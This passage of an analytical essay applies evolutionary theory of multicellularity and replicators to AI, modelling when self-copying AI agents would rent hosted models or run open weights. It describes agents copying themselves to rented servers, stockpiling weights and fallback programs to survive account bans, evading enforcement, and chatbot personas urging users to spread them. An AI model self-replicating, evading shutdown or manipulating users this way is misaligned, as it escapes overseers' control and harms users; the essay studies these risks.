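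A parallel treatment tested whether the cheats mattered. It used the same vials, timing and replacements, but the researchers discarded the cheats and started both phases with glue-makers. These mats also came to leave more daughters, but they contained more cells too, and the cells' better growth fully explained the increase in daughters. The mats also produced cheats later and less often. Selection on single cells would have produced the same changes in the cells without selection on groups.

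In *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity* (2020), Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues reported another treatment from the same period. The lineages again alternated between mats and cheats for ten generations, but after each mat phase the researchers pooled the cheats from all the surviving mats in a population and divided the mixture among eight vials. A single glue-maker still founded every new mat. This time the number of cells per mat rose, and the mats' success in leaving daughters did not measurably change.

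One cause was a trade-off among the 15 ancestral lineages, in which those that grew the densest glue-makers tended to be worst at switching (a correlation of about −0.7). When cheats from eight mats competed in one vial for three days, the lineage that ended up with the most glue-makers founded the next mat, so selection favored density at the expense of switching. Pooling also reduced the differences between groups, because a mat that produced cheats early could fill the pool with its own descendants, which then dominated all eight vials. The researchers inferred this loss of variation only from how alike the mats looked.

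Pooling is harmless if the cells separate again before they compete. In Black and colleagues' model the founders also come from a common pool, but each then grows alone on its patch, whereas the pooled bacteria grew together for three days before the researchers chose the founders. Rose and colleagues suggest that competition among pooled cells helps explain why social amoebae, whose cells feed separately and gather into a group when food runs out, have remained simple for millions of years. Many complex animals release sperm that compete in open water, but Rose and colleagues think this arose only after the animals' ancestors had become well-integrated individuals.

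### When groups take over the imposed properties

Bourrat (2022), in *Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality by Endogenization of Scaffolded Properties*, calls a group "Darwinian-like" if it varies, reproduces and passes on its traits only because of a structure outside it, such as the reed or vial in the case of the mat. The group becomes a Darwinian individual when mechanisms within it produce those properties and continue to do so after conditions change. He calls this shift from external to internal causes endogenisation.

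Bourrat simulated this with cells on a grid of 200 patches. A single inherited trait set both how fast a cell grew and how sticky it was. Slow-growing cells were sticky, so they tended to stay on their patch and keep newcomers out. Every few generations, if the cells on a patch were sticky enough, one of them could leave and start a new group. If the cells on a patch outgrew its food, they all died.

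When cells could also move between patches at any time, the average growth rate always climbed almost to its maximum of 2. The rate usually fell below 0.3 when an ecological scaffold limited movement to the times when new groups could be founded. Bourrat then kept the scaffold in place for the first 1,500 cell generations of a 30,000-generation run and removed it afterward. Small groups with frequent chances to found new ones kept a growth rate below about 0.5 until the end. Large groups, or groups with long waits between foundings, went back to fast growth.

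The small groups lasted because each mutation changed the growth rate only slightly. A cell that grew a little faster than its neighbours helped exhaust the patch sooner, but was still too slow to do well by spreading alone. No single mutation could produce a cell fast enough to take over.

Bourrat describes these results as preliminary, and the model helps the groups considerably. In every run, the program includes regular opportunities to found a new group and gives sticky cells the ability to use them. The simulation therefore shows that groups can keep a way of reproducing after the barriers between patches disappear, but not how it would evolve in the first place.

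*Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues, 2024) gives more general conditions for such a change to last. In the original environment, solitary and collective behaviour must both be stable, and intermediate behaviour must do worse than either. The ecological scaffold must make solitary behaviour unstable and stay in place until the population has passed the intermediate stage. After that, the population can't easily return, because the first steps back would lower its fitness. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis.

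In an example from Doulcier and colleagues, a cell uses each unit of food either to divide or to leave for an empty patch. On patches with 100 units, cells that start out ignoring their neighbours largely continue to do so. On patches with 20 units, selection favours full coordination, in which a cell always divides when alone and always leaves when it has company. Coordinated cells turn 100 units of food into 50 founders, the most possible, so they stay coordinated when the large patches return. If the period on small patches is too short, the cells go back to their old behaviour. A simpler trait, a fixed chance of dividing regardless of neighbours, changes with patch size, so the small patches have no lasting effect on it.

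Suitable surroundings may not need to be common. In another simulation, Doulcier and colleagues arranged patches from rich to poor and started the population on the richest. Coordination evolved only on poorer patches, with fewer than about 39 units, but the coordinated cells later spread back to the rich patches and displaced the original type. But most groups in these models contain only one or two cells at a time, and the hysteresis tends to disappear when groups are large. The food also remains in separate patches after the ecological scaffold is removed.

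### Artificial selection and internal causes

A sceptic could object that this is just artificial selection applied to groups. A farmer who breeds only from the most productive flocks will change the flocks, but that doesn't explain how flocks could arise without farmers. The objection fits some of the work. *Scaffolds and Scaffolding* (Neto, Meynell and Jones, 2023) describes a model, also from Rainey's circle, in which the communities of red and blue microbes closest to purple supply the next generation. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology describes a laboratory device that discards droplets of bacteria whose colour is too dull and splits the brightest in two. Rainey sees such contrived arrangements as a way to engineer transitions, perhaps even between humans and AI.

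The *Pseudomonas* experiments are less open to the objection because nobody ranked the mats. A mat failed if it collapsed or if the next cell type didn't appear, and a survivor chosen at random replaced it. But the experimenters set the length of each phase, required a cycle with two cell types and carried the cells from vial to vial. The experiments show how groups evolve once such a structure exists, but not how often one arises in nature.

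Tidal pools that the sea refills and hosts that a few microbes infect are two natural candidates for an ecological scaffold. In *Individuality Through Ecology*, Bourrat concedes that actual cases are hard to find, because such scaffolds are temporary. That may well be true, but it also makes the hypothesis hard to check against the history of life.

Another worry is that the groups only seem to evolve. The biologist George Williams pointed out that a herd can be fast simply because its deer are fast. Such herds escape predators, and the herds that descend from them are also fast, but the speed of each deer explains all of this. Bourrat answers that cells on a patch affect one another through the food they share, whereas the deer's speeds are independent. He still thinks an outside structure can't make a group a full individual. The philosopher Ellen Clarke, by contrast, allows outside mechanisms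 to count, at least early in a transition, if they are stable enough for their effects to be heritable. Bourrat replies that scattered patches of grass, by keeping deer in separate herds, would then bring each herd much closer to being an individual.

Many biologists begin with changes inside the organisms instead, an approach Bourrat calls internalist. In laboratory "snowflake" yeast, a mutation prevents daughter cells from separating, and the resulting cluster reproduces when cells die and pieces break off. The clusters are distinct and resemble their parents without the help of patches. Other internalists explain transitions by a transfer of fitness from cells to groups. Bourrat objects that some versions of that theory assume groups can already hold together and control their members, which brings back the original circularity. This objection doesn't apply to the yeast, because its clusters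 reproduce through abilities that single cells already had.

Kin selection can account for the patch model too, since Hamilton's rule predicts restraint among cells that descend from a single founder. An internalist can start by taking relatedness as given, while Black and colleagues want to explain it by the way food and dispersal divide up the population. Bourrat regards the approaches as complementary and suggests they could combine if waste built up around feeding cells until it trapped them, so that the cells created their own patch. The yeast shows that a transition can begin without an ecological scaffold, and Bourrat doesn't claim otherwise.

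### Removing the support

Neto and colleagues complain that many writers use the word "scaffold" for almost anything that makes an outcome easier. They note that one common definition would include an automatic door, because it helps people enter a shop. In their own account, the supported system has to change in response to the support, and may later be able to do without it. Researchers can test whether a group still needs the support by removing it and watching whether the group continues to reproduce as a unit.

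*Experimental snowball earth viscosity drives the evolution of motile multicellularity* reports that some algae of a normally single-celled species, *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, evolved into swimming groups when grown in thickened liquid. The groups' offspring already had several cells when they were released. After 70 generations back in normal liquid, the swimming groups remained, but large clumps that could not swim had disappeared. Thick liquid doesn't divide a population into patches, so it is not an ecological scaffold in Black and colleagues' sense. But returning the algae to normal liquid distinguished groups that needed thick liquid from groups that could reproduce without it.

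The *Pseudomonas* lineages would probably do less well. The genetic switch made the change between cell types more reliable, but researchers still moved the cells to new vials every generation.

A group that passes the test at first may still fail later. Neto and colleagues point out that if the structure has eliminated every selfish type, cooperation can continue after the structure is removed until a new selfish mutant appears. In one of Bourrat's simulations, with at most 12 cells to a patch and a chance to found new groups every nine generations, the return to fast growth would have taken more than 30,000 generations. The observation therefore has to last long enough for mutants to arise and spread.

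Researchers also have to remove the right supports, which are those that keep groups apart, limit the number of founders or carry the founders to new places. Removing these one at a time would show which of the jobs the group can do for itself. Starving a group would not show whether it is an individual, because every organism dies without food. For Bourrat, individuality comes in degrees, and a group that withstands a wider range of disturbances has more of it. By that measure, a mat that could send out its own founders but still needed a reed to hold it up would be more of an individual than one that needed help with both.

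## When does a replicator carry its own copying machinery?

A replicator that carries its own copying machinery can go on reproducing when an outside supplier fails. But evolution often removes this machinery because it takes time and materials to copy, and a replicator that can use another replicator's machinery may leave more descendants without its own.

### Viral RNA in a test tube

In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) supplied RNA from the virus Qβ with the enzyme that copies it. They let the RNA replicate, moved a small sample to a fresh tube containing the enzyme, and repeated this 74 times. Inside a bacterium, this RNA has to encode the virus's coat and part of the enzyme. In the test tube it needed to do neither, because the researchers provided the enzyme and transferred the RNA themselves.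 Over the series, they cut the time allowed for copying from 20 minutes to 5, so the molecules that finished first supplied most of the next sample.

After the fourth transfer, the tubes no longer produced RNA that could infect bacteria. By the 74th, the RNA had lost 83% of its length. The short version produced new RNA 2.6 times as fast as the original by amount of material, and since each copy was only 17% as long, the number of copies grew about 15 times as fast (2.6 ÷ 0.17). According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final RNA had lost all three of its original genes but still had the sequence that the enzyme recognises.

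The experiment made it unusually safe for the RNA to depend on an enzyme it did not make. The enzyme never ran out, and the short copying times favored speed above everything else. In a bacterium, the shortened RNA could not have made its own enzyme or a coat to carry it to the next cell.

Even the intact Qβ virus depends on its bacterial host for part of its copying enzyme. *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* explains that the viral RNA encodes only the catalytic part, which has to join two bacterial proteins before it works. The RNA parasites in the droplet experiments had lost the gene for even that part.

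### Viruses and bacteria inside insects

Viruses differ in how much of the cell's machinery they use. A parvovirus has only about 5,000 DNA letters and no gene for a DNA-copying enzyme, so it must wait until the infected cell copies its own DNA. Poxviruses multiply outside the cell's nucleus, away from the enzymes that copy the cell's DNA, and carry genes for their own copying enzymes. The poxvirus in the smallpox vaccine has about 190,000 pairs of DNA letters, but it still relies on the cell to make its proteins.

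Biologists disagree about whether viruses descend from cells that lost their copying machinery or from genes that escaped from cells. Viruses are therefore evidence that a replicator can rely on another's machinery for a very long time, but not that every such replicator once had its own. Viruses can do without the machinery only because cells carry it. Solé, Kempes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* that all genome copying on Earth ultimately depends on cells that reproduce.

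Bacteria that live inside insect cells have lost genes. *Buchnera*, which lives in aphids and passes from mother to offspring, has about 640,000 pairs of DNA letters, roughly a seventh as many as its relative *E. coli*. The aphid provides a stable home and many nutrients, and *Buchnera* makes amino acids that the aphid's diet of sap lacks. It has kept much of the machinery for copying its own DNA, but it can't live outside the insect.

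Not all of these losses helped *Buchnera*. Only a few bacteria pass to each young aphid, so harmful mutations can spread by chance, and a bacterium shut inside an insect rarely meets others from which it could regain a lost gene. A replicator can therefore become more dependent without benefiting from it. *Buchnera*'s dependence is relatively safe, because an aphid that stopped supporting its bacteria would have fewer offspring. Spiegelman's RNA lacked this protection, because its supplier's reproduction did not depend on it.

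### Losing what neighbours provide

Free-living bacteria can also lose functions that their neighbours perform. The Black Queen hypothesis explains this loss through leaky functions, which *Vesicle-associated exudates from Alteromonas enhance growth and survival of Prochlorococcus* defines as functions whose benefits the organism performing them can't keep entirely to itself. A cell that loses the genes for a leaky function no longer uses resources to perform it, but still receives some of the benefit from neighbours that do. The neighbours need not be relatives or get anything in return.

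Biologists devised the hypothesis to explain *Prochlorococcus*, the most numerous photosynthetic organism in the open ocean. It lacks catalase, an enzyme that breaks down toxic hydrogen peroxide. Other microbes remove peroxide from the water around them, which protects *Prochlorococcus* too. *Dependence of the Cyanobacterium Prochlorococcus on Hydrogen Peroxide Scavenging Microbes for Growth* reports that the types most common near the surface, where there is more peroxide, are less resistant to it than a type that lives deeper. This would be puzzling if each type had to protect itself.

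The benefit of losing a function depends on how many other cells still perform it. *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes* explains that once these helpers become scarce, losing the function is no longer beneficial, so some helpers should remain. But *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* notes that the spread of cells that have lost a gene does not guarantee stable coexistence with the cells that supply them.

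Depending on other organisms is safer when several kinds can supply what is needed. Biologists first thought that *Prochlorococcus* relied on bacteria that feed on organic matter to remove peroxide. *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress* reports that competing photosynthetic microbes also remove it, and suggests that these competitors contributed to the loss of catalase in *Prochlorococcus*, though nobody can now test this.

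Catalase keeps a cell alive rather than copying its genes, but the same reasoning applies to any machinery that a replicator can use without carrying it. Takeuchi, Fullmer and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Constructive Black Queen hypothesis* that new functions can evolve under the same conditions that favour gene loss, so lineages don't necessarily become simpler.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

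In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann designed a machine that carries both a description of itself and the means to build from it. It has four parts. A constructor (A) builds whatever a description specifies, using loose parts from its surroundings. A duplicator (B) copies descriptions, and a controller (C) makes A and B act in the right order. The fourth part is a tape with a description of A, B and C, written φ(A + B + C).

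To reproduce, the controller first has the duplicator copy the tape. The constructor then follows the description and builds a new A, B and C. Finally, the controller attaches the copied tape to the new machine and releases it:

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → two copies of (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

The history *From Idea to Reality* explains that von Neumann's self-replicating machine uses its tape in two ways, as instructions when it builds and as plain data when it copies. The tape therefore doesn't need to contain a description of itself, which would in turn need its own description, and so on without end. Solé and colleagues compare the tape to DNA and the machine's constructor to the ribosome, which makes a cell's proteins. Von Neumann worked out this arrangement before biologists knew the structure of DNA.

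The design also allows evolution. Suppose the tape describes an extra device, D, that does some other job. If a random change alters the description of D, the offspring gets a different D and can still reproduce. A change in the description of A, B or C usually makes the offspring sterile. A replicator that carries its own copying machinery therefore takes longer to copy, and mutations can break that machinery. No mutation in Spiegelman's shortened RNA could damage the enzyme, since the RNA no longer encoded it.

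Even von Neumann's machine was not fully self-sufficient. It needed an ample supply of ready-made parts, and the design left out fuel and repair. His detailed version was set on a grid, where one machine and its tape would occupy about 200,000 squares. No one ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995. Solé and colleagues add that a slight error typically destroys machines of this kind, whereas cells benefit from self-assembling materials such as membranes.

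### Programs that run other programs' code

Around 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a computer system in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. His first program had 80 instructions. It measured its own length, reserved a block of memory and copied itself there one instruction at a time. Other programs could not overwrite its code, but they could read and run it.

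Parasites soon appeared. In one case, a mutation changed the marker at the start of the copying code into the marker for the end of the program. The program therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long, and its offspring lacked the copying code. Such an offspring couldn't reproduce alone, but it searched nearby memory for copying code and, if it found a neighbour's, ran that. The parasite took nothing directly from the neighbour but then competed with it for space.

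*Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) attributes the shrinking of Tierra's programs to selection for fast copying. The University of Delaware's Messenger reported that the smallest program had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. But shrinking depended on how Ray allocated processor time. When he gave programs time in proportion to their length, so that length itself was not a disadvantage, populations in several long runs stayed near 80 instructions for a while and then jumped to between 400 and 800.

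Borrowing copying code also put parasites at risk. When their hosts, the original programs, became scarce, most parasites could find no copying code within reach and died, and the hosts then recovered. Some hosts evolved to exploit the parasites. When a parasite ran such a host's code, it lost its record of its own location and length and began copying the host instead. These hosts drove the parasites to extinction.

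The hosts can also go extinct. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, studied short programs that copy one another rather than themselves. Parasites without copying code appeared almost at once and spread faster because they were shorter. Twelve of 20 populations died out.

In one of the eight survivors, the copying programs evolved checks on what they copied. A program passed control to its partner partway through and made a copy only if the partner's code passed control back. Existing parasites lacked that code, but new parasites with it soon arose, and the copying programs added further checks. At one point, only 323 of 5,671 reactions involved parasites. With so few parasites, the checks did more harm than good. Simpler programs then spread, and the parasites returned. So when suppliers restrict access, borrowers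 may evolve ways around the restrictions instead of acquiring their own machinery.

### When programs also have to work

Spiegelman's RNA only had to replicate. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) studied programs that could also gain by solving problems. The experiment began with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each, divided into 32 groups, each with its own polynomial to calculate. A correct answer raised a program's chance of interacting with another from 30% to as much as 100% per round. In an interaction, the computer joined the two programs and ran the combined code. One program replaced the other only if the combined code happened to copy it.

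The first successful replicators copied two bytes at a time, using a series of instructions that filled all 32 bytes of the program. The number of solved problems fell as these replicators spread. Later replicators used a single processor instruction to copy a whole block. They needed only a few bytes for copying and could use the rest for arithmetic, so the number of solved problems rose again.

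The compact method also took over without a reward for solving problems, because mutations broke it less often, but it took over much sooner with the reward. When Cicala and colleagues removed the block-copy instruction and its close relatives, programs evolved a loop that copied one byte at a time. This loop consistently took over when problem-solving was rewarded, but without the reward the takeover was still incomplete after ten million rounds.

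These programs kept their copying code because others overwrote any program that couldn't copy itself. They still relied on the processor for the copying instruction, and the most compact method left most of the work to the processor. In another version, the experimenters' software did all the copying, and every copy was exact apart from separate random mutations. Programs no longer needed space for even a little copying code, so they could use all 32 bytes for arithmetic, and they solved more of the harder problems.

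### A condition for carrying or borrowing

A simple model, offered only as an illustration, puts these costs and risks together. Suppose a borrower leaves R copies per generation if it has a supplier and none if it loses its supplier. Carrying the machinery reduces reproduction by a fraction k, so a carrier leaves (1 − k)R copies. Each borrower has a probability q of losing its supplier in any generation, independently of the others, so borrowers leave (1 − q)R copies on average. Carriers gain on borrowers when

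(1 − k)R > (1 − q)R, which means q > k.

The table shows two cases with k = 0.3. In both, the population starts with equal numbers of carriers and borrowers.

| Chance of losing the supplier | Average copies per borrower | Copies per carrier | After ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1 | 0.9R | 0.7R | About 12 borrowers per carrier |
| q = 0.4 | 0.6R | 0.7R | About 5 carriers per borrower |

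Spiegelman's RNA had a q of zero, so any disadvantage from carrying the enzyme gene was enough for selection to favour losing it. Cicala's programs were close to the other extreme, because other programs would rarely copy one that lacked copying code.

The condition shows which type's share grows, but the numbers of both may be shrinking. If R is 1.3, k is 0.3 and q is 0.4, carriers leave 0.91 copies each and borrowers 0.78, so both die out.

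In the Black Queen case, q rises as borrowers become more common. If k were 0.3 and q were 0.6 times the borrowers' share of the population, carriers and borrowers would do equally well when each made up half. Alternative suppliers lower q. A borrower with two independent suppliers, each with a 40% chance of failing, loses both only 16% of the time, so borrowing is again the better option when k is 0.3. This holds only if the suppliers don't fail for the same reason.

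### Losing every supplier at once

The result changes if one supplier serves every borrower and can cut them all off at once. Suppose individual borrowers never lose access on their own, but in each generation the supplier has a 2% chance of cutting off all of them permanently. With k still at 0.3, the ratio of borrowers to carriers grows by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, in every generation before the cutoff.

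In a population that stays at one million and starts with equal numbers of carriers and non-carriers, a cutoff after ten generations would leave about 27,000 carriers. These could multiply again if each left more than one copy on average. If no cutoff happens, the expected number of carriers falls below one by generation 39. The chance of going that long without a cutoff is 45%. If the carriers have disappeared, the next cutoff ends the whole population.

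Even with a 2% risk of a cutoff in each generation, a borrower leaves 0.98R copies on average, compared with 0.7R for a carrier. But over many generations, that average comes from the increasingly rare cases in which the supplier never cuts borrowers off. The chance of reaching generation 200 without a cutoff is less than 2%. Borrowers can therefore dominate for a long time even though they will almost certainly go extinct eventually.

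Selection can't prevent this, because it acts only on differences in reproduction that have already occurred. Until the cutoff, the carriers' machinery only slows them down. Occasional smaller cutoffs, or separate places with different suppliers, could keep some carriers in the population.

### Renting a model or running one

An AI agent can rent its model by paying a company for access, or carry its own by running openly published weights. Either way, its identity and instructions can stay in small text files. Here k is the reproduction an agent gives up by running its own model. An agent that needs expensive hardware, or whose open model is worse at its work, might produce only seven copies in the time a renter produces ten. The chance that the company closes a renter's account or refuses its requests before the renter can reproduce is q.

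Because q is a risk per generation, it depends on how quickly agents copy themselves. Suppose a company closes 2% of agents' accounts each week. Agents that reproduce weekly have a q of 0.02, but those that reproduce every 20 weeks have a q of about 0.33. If k is 0.3, the fast agents do better by renting copying machinery and the slow ones by carrying their own.

An agent that runs its own weights still needs a computer, which it will probably rent. If hosts shut down renters and carriers equally often, both types shrink by the same proportion and the condition q > k still applies. But a carrier may need specialised machines that fewer hosts offer. Suppose k is 0.3, q is 0.4, and hosts shut down 20% of carriers but only 5% of renters per generation. Carriers then leave 0.7 × 0.8 × R = 0.56R copies and renters leave 0.6 × 0.95 × R = 0.57R, so renting does slightly better, even though q > k.

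A higher price for hosted models would favour carrying, because renters would have less money for new copies, which would shrink k. If k fell from 0.3 to 0.05, even a 10% chance of losing access would make carrying the better strategy. The number of renters matters less directly than in the Black Queen case, since a company that earns money from them can add capacity. Renting therefore need not become harder as carriers disappear, although a large population of self-copying agents might attract more enforcement.

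Reliable access favours renting copying machinery over carrying it, especially if an agent can switch between companies. Switching offers less protection if the companies share information about banned customers or obey the same government order, because the agent could then lose several suppliers at once.

Smaller capable models would make it easier for a replicator to carry its own weights. A model a tenth the size of eggsyntax's one-terabyte example would upload over a slow home connection in about 22 hours instead of more than nine days. A new copy could also download the weights from a public website, so its parent wouldn't have to upload them, but the replicator would then depend on the website as another supplier.

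Enforcement against renters would favour carriers only if some carriers already existed. Suppose there is one carrier for every 10,000 renters, and account closures raise q from 0.1 to 0.4 while k stays at 0.3. Carriers would then take about 60 generations to become as numerous as renters. An immediate ban on all renters would leave only carriers, or nothing if there were none. Partial enforcement might favour renters that are better at avoiding detection, much as the checks in Hickinbotham and colleagues' experiment led to parasites that could pass them.

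The model treats carrying as a fixed inherited trait, but people and agents can plan. An owner who expects a ban can download an open model in advance, and a capable agent might do the same. The agent could then keep renting until the ban and put off most of the cost of running its own model. But it would have to arrange the switch beforehand, because an agent that has lost its only model can't carry out a plan to find another. For example, it could set up an ordinary program that starts the open model when the rented one stops responding.

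## Which AI systems come closest to reproducing as units?

All of today's AI systems need outside help to multiply, but some already form lineages. People fine-tune published model weights into new models, and others then fine-tune those. Users and agents can copy an OpenClaw agent, whose identity fits in about 50 kilobytes of text. Some users spread chatbot personas, characters that reappear across conversations. The table compares these candidates on six points.

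| | Weights and their fine-tuned descendants | Agent files | Chatbot personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do offspring inherit? | The parent's trained numbers, as a starting point | Identity, instructions and memories | The wording of a prompt or description, and some of the character |
| Who makes the copies? | Developers and people who download the model | The user, or the agent through the user's accounts | Users who post and paste the text, often at the chatbot's suggestion |
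| Where does variation come from? | Further training and merging | Edits by the user and the agent | Rewriting by users and chatbots, and differences between models |
| What decides survival? | Benchmark scores, downloads and company decisions | Whether someone keeps the agent and pays for it | Whether people keep talking to it and posting about it |
| Do the parts share a reproductive fate? | The numbers in one model do, but the hardware and framework are separate | Usually the files do, but the framework and model are separate | No. Text, character and model can each continue without the others |
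| Does it survive losing its supplier? | Yes if others hold copies, otherwise no | Yes if it can switch to another model, though its behaviour may change | The text does, but the character may change or fail to appear |

Agent files come closest to reproducing as units, because an agent can copy them itself and edit what the copies inherit, but they still fall well short. Weights pass on far more information but do nothing until someone runs them. Personas have spread without anyone organising it, but it is unclear how much copying contributed.

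### Families of models

A fine-tuned model begins with its parent's weights, so its descent is unusually clear. In simplified form, *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes the relation as

θ_child = FT(θ_parent, D)

where θ stands for a model's weights, FT for fine-tuning and D for the new training data. Each fine-tuned model has exactly one parent, so a family forms a tree. Merged models are an exception, since they have two or more parents.

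Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced such families among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. In one family, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. It had 18 direct offspring, five of them fine-tuned models and 13 quantised copies, which store the same numbers less precisely. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had offspring of their own.

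Models from the same family resembled one another more than models chosen at random did. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more alike than a parent and its child. Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern. Suppose a parent has 100 traits, and ten of them change at random in each child. Each child shares 90 traits with the parent, while two siblings share only about 81. If the same ten changes occur in both children, the siblings share all 100 traits with each other but still only 90 with the parent.

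Fine-tuners seem to make similar changes. Laufer and colleagues found that models drifted towards English, towards permissive licences (sometimes against the terms of the parent's licence) and towards shorter, more standardised documentation. Some of the resemblance between siblings therefore comes from their shared surroundings. But the researchers compared the models' labels and documentation, not their weights. Two models uploaded with the same automatic template will have similar labels even if they behave differently.

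A model's weights share a reproductive fate, because a model that has lost a large part of them is usually useless. Whether the weights survive the loss of a supplier depends on who holds copies. A developer can withdraw a model that only it holds, but not an open model that thousands of people have downloaded. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said it would shut down an older model, GPT-4o. Fortune (2026) reports that users protested and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within days to keep it for paying customers. According to Futurism's *Not Ready to Say Goodbye*, the company then set 13 February 2026 as the date for withdrawing it permanently. GPT-4o's popularity kept it available for about six more months, but its users had no copy to run afterwards.

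### Agents that edit what they pass on

A copy of an OpenClaw agent inherits its parent's memories, whereas animals can teach their young but can't pass on memories at birth. The Bau Lab says its agents keep daily notes, review them periodically and move the important parts to a long-term memory file, MEMORY.md. Another file, AGENTS.md, contains instructions for how the agent should behave, such as when to stay quiet in a group chat. The agent can rewrite any of these files, so a copy made in June would start with lessons its parent learned in May.

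An agent's files don't have to be copied together. A user could copy SOUL.md alone and get an agent with the parent's personality but none of its memories, or combine one agent's personality with another's instructions. An agent's files are therefore easier to separate than the numbers in one model.

BobClaw, the agent that copied itself to a rented server, was an invented example. The Bau Lab describes a real agent, FLUX, that came into being through conversation with another agent, Ash, "rather than human setup". Setting up a new agent counts as reproduction only if the new agent resembles the one that set it up more than it resembles other agents, and it isn't clear that FLUX resembles Ash in this way. FLUX mainly makes generative art and daily briefings, while Ash runs a chat server for experiments, and the lab doesn't describe FLUX as inheriting any of Ash's files.

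The same kind of files can work with models from different suppliers, since some of the lab's agents run on Anthropic's Claude and others on Kimi K2.5, an open model. Some hosts offer small servers for free, so an agent's first few copies might cost almost nothing.

People currently decide which agents survive, but they could stop doing so through neglect. Suppose Alice forgets about BobClaw and its copy while her card keeps paying for both. Their survival then depends on the card, the host and the model company, and nobody is judging whether the agents are useful. That would move the pair towards the ecosystem regime even if neither agent tried to escape. It wouldn't yet create a growing lineage, because the card has a limit and neither agent has a reason to copy itself again unless one comes from its files or its model.

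### Personas and the text that produces them

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez examined hundreds of Reddit accounts whose owners had become absorbed in a chatbot character. Many of these users believed they had awakened a conscious being. The characters talked at length about spirals, recursion and their own awareness, so Lopez named them Spiral Personas. Many of the personas encouraged their users to post manifestos, start forums and help other people awaken similar characters.

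Lopez distinguishes two kinds of text that users copied. A seed is a short prompt meant to produce a Spiral Persona in a new conversation. A spore is a longer record of a particular character, meant to let that character continue in another conversation or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half the time they produced a character of the expected type.

*Persona Parasitology* (Douglas, 2026) argues that the replicator is the pattern of information, which can pass between models and people, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A sneeze, for example, helps a cold virus spread, but the next patient inherits only the virus. Similarly, a friendly and apparently sincere persona might come from a text whose spread harms its users, so the persona's manners are a poor guide to the text's effects.

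Douglas expects the effects to depend on how the text travels. A text that relies on a long relationship with the user does better if the user stays well enough to continue the relationship. One that spreads through public posts needs the user only until the post is up. One that enters later models' training data no longer needs the user, so selection would do little to limit the harm it causes. Douglas predicted that distinct strains would appear within about a year, and wrote that personas that still looked uniform in late 2026 would count against strong selection. That test is weak if few people are involved, since the texts would have passed through few generations.

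The personas also may not have descended from one another. Lopez found that users were often upset to see other people posting what they thought were their own discoveries. These users suspected theft, but Lopez concluded that the main themes had usually arisen independently. Many of the forums they created had only about ten subscribers, which also makes widespread copying less likely. If GPT-4o produced similar characters whenever it had similar conversations, the resemblance came from the model. Douglas allows for this by comparing the patterns to prions, misfolded proteins that can appear spontaneously and then cause other proteins to misfold.

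### After GPT-4o

The timing suggests that GPT-4o mattered more than copying. The great majority of the cases Lopez found began with GPT-4o. There were almost none before January 2025, and numbers rose sharply at the start of April, days after an update to the model. They fell noticeably in August, when OpenAI first withdrew it. Someone who had tracked individual cases checked them again in December and found only about half still active. A moderator of r/ControlProblem, a Reddit forum that used to receive many posts about such cases, later had the impression that these posts had fallen to between a third and a half of their former number. A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* wrote that new cases seemed to have stopped forming at scale once GPT-4o was gone.

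None of this is a systematic count. GPT-4o returned within days of its August withdrawal, though many users suspected it was a weaker version, so its absence alone can't explain that month's decline. The December check came before the final withdrawal and measured whether old cases had lasted, and many online enthusiasms fade anyway. Lopez also found new cases that began after the August withdrawal. The evidence supports a decline, but not a precise estimate of its size or a single cause.

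Some invented numbers show why a decline matters for the question of copying. Suppose GPT-4o starts 800 new cases a month, and copied text from each case leads to an average of 0.2 more the next month. The total settles at 1,000 new cases a month, with 800 from GPT-4o and 200 from copied text. If GPT-4o disappears, the next three months bring about 200, 40 and 8 new cases. But if each case led to an average of 1.2 others, the personas would keep multiplying without GPT-4o.

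The actual decline looks more like the first situation. Copying happened, but it probably couldn't sustain the population. The withdrawal may also have made copying less effective, because a seed needs a model that responds to it. Individual characters could still survive. Lopez found that users often moved them to other companies' models, and some people with romantic AI companions reportedly switched from GPT-4o to Claude with little interruption.

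### Three routes to a human–AI individual

The candidates so far consist of AI alone. Rainey, whose group studied the bacterial mats, asks whether people and AI could together become a unit that reproduces. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes three routes, which differ mainly in what reproduces.

On one route, an AI system persists and keeps its improvements as developers retrain and update it, but it has no offspring. Rainey places today's large language models in this category. Such a system could still act as an ecological scaffold by changing which people or groups do well. In an extreme case, institutions might allow people to have children only if they used a particular AI system. Human reproduction would then depend on the AI, but the human–AI pair would still not reproduce. Persistence without offspring describes a service such as ChatGPT, where one version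 replaces another, better than it describes open models such as Granite, whose family tree contains parents and offspring.

In another route, AI lineages first reproduce and evolve by themselves, and people then form partnerships with them, much as the ancestor of complex cells did with the bacterium that became the mitochondrion. Because the partners' interests could differ, each would need some way to punish or leave a partner that exploited it. Lopez's users call themselves and their personas "dyads", but the reproduction of the two isn't linked. A user doesn't have more children when the persona's text spreads, and the text can spread to people with no connection to the user.

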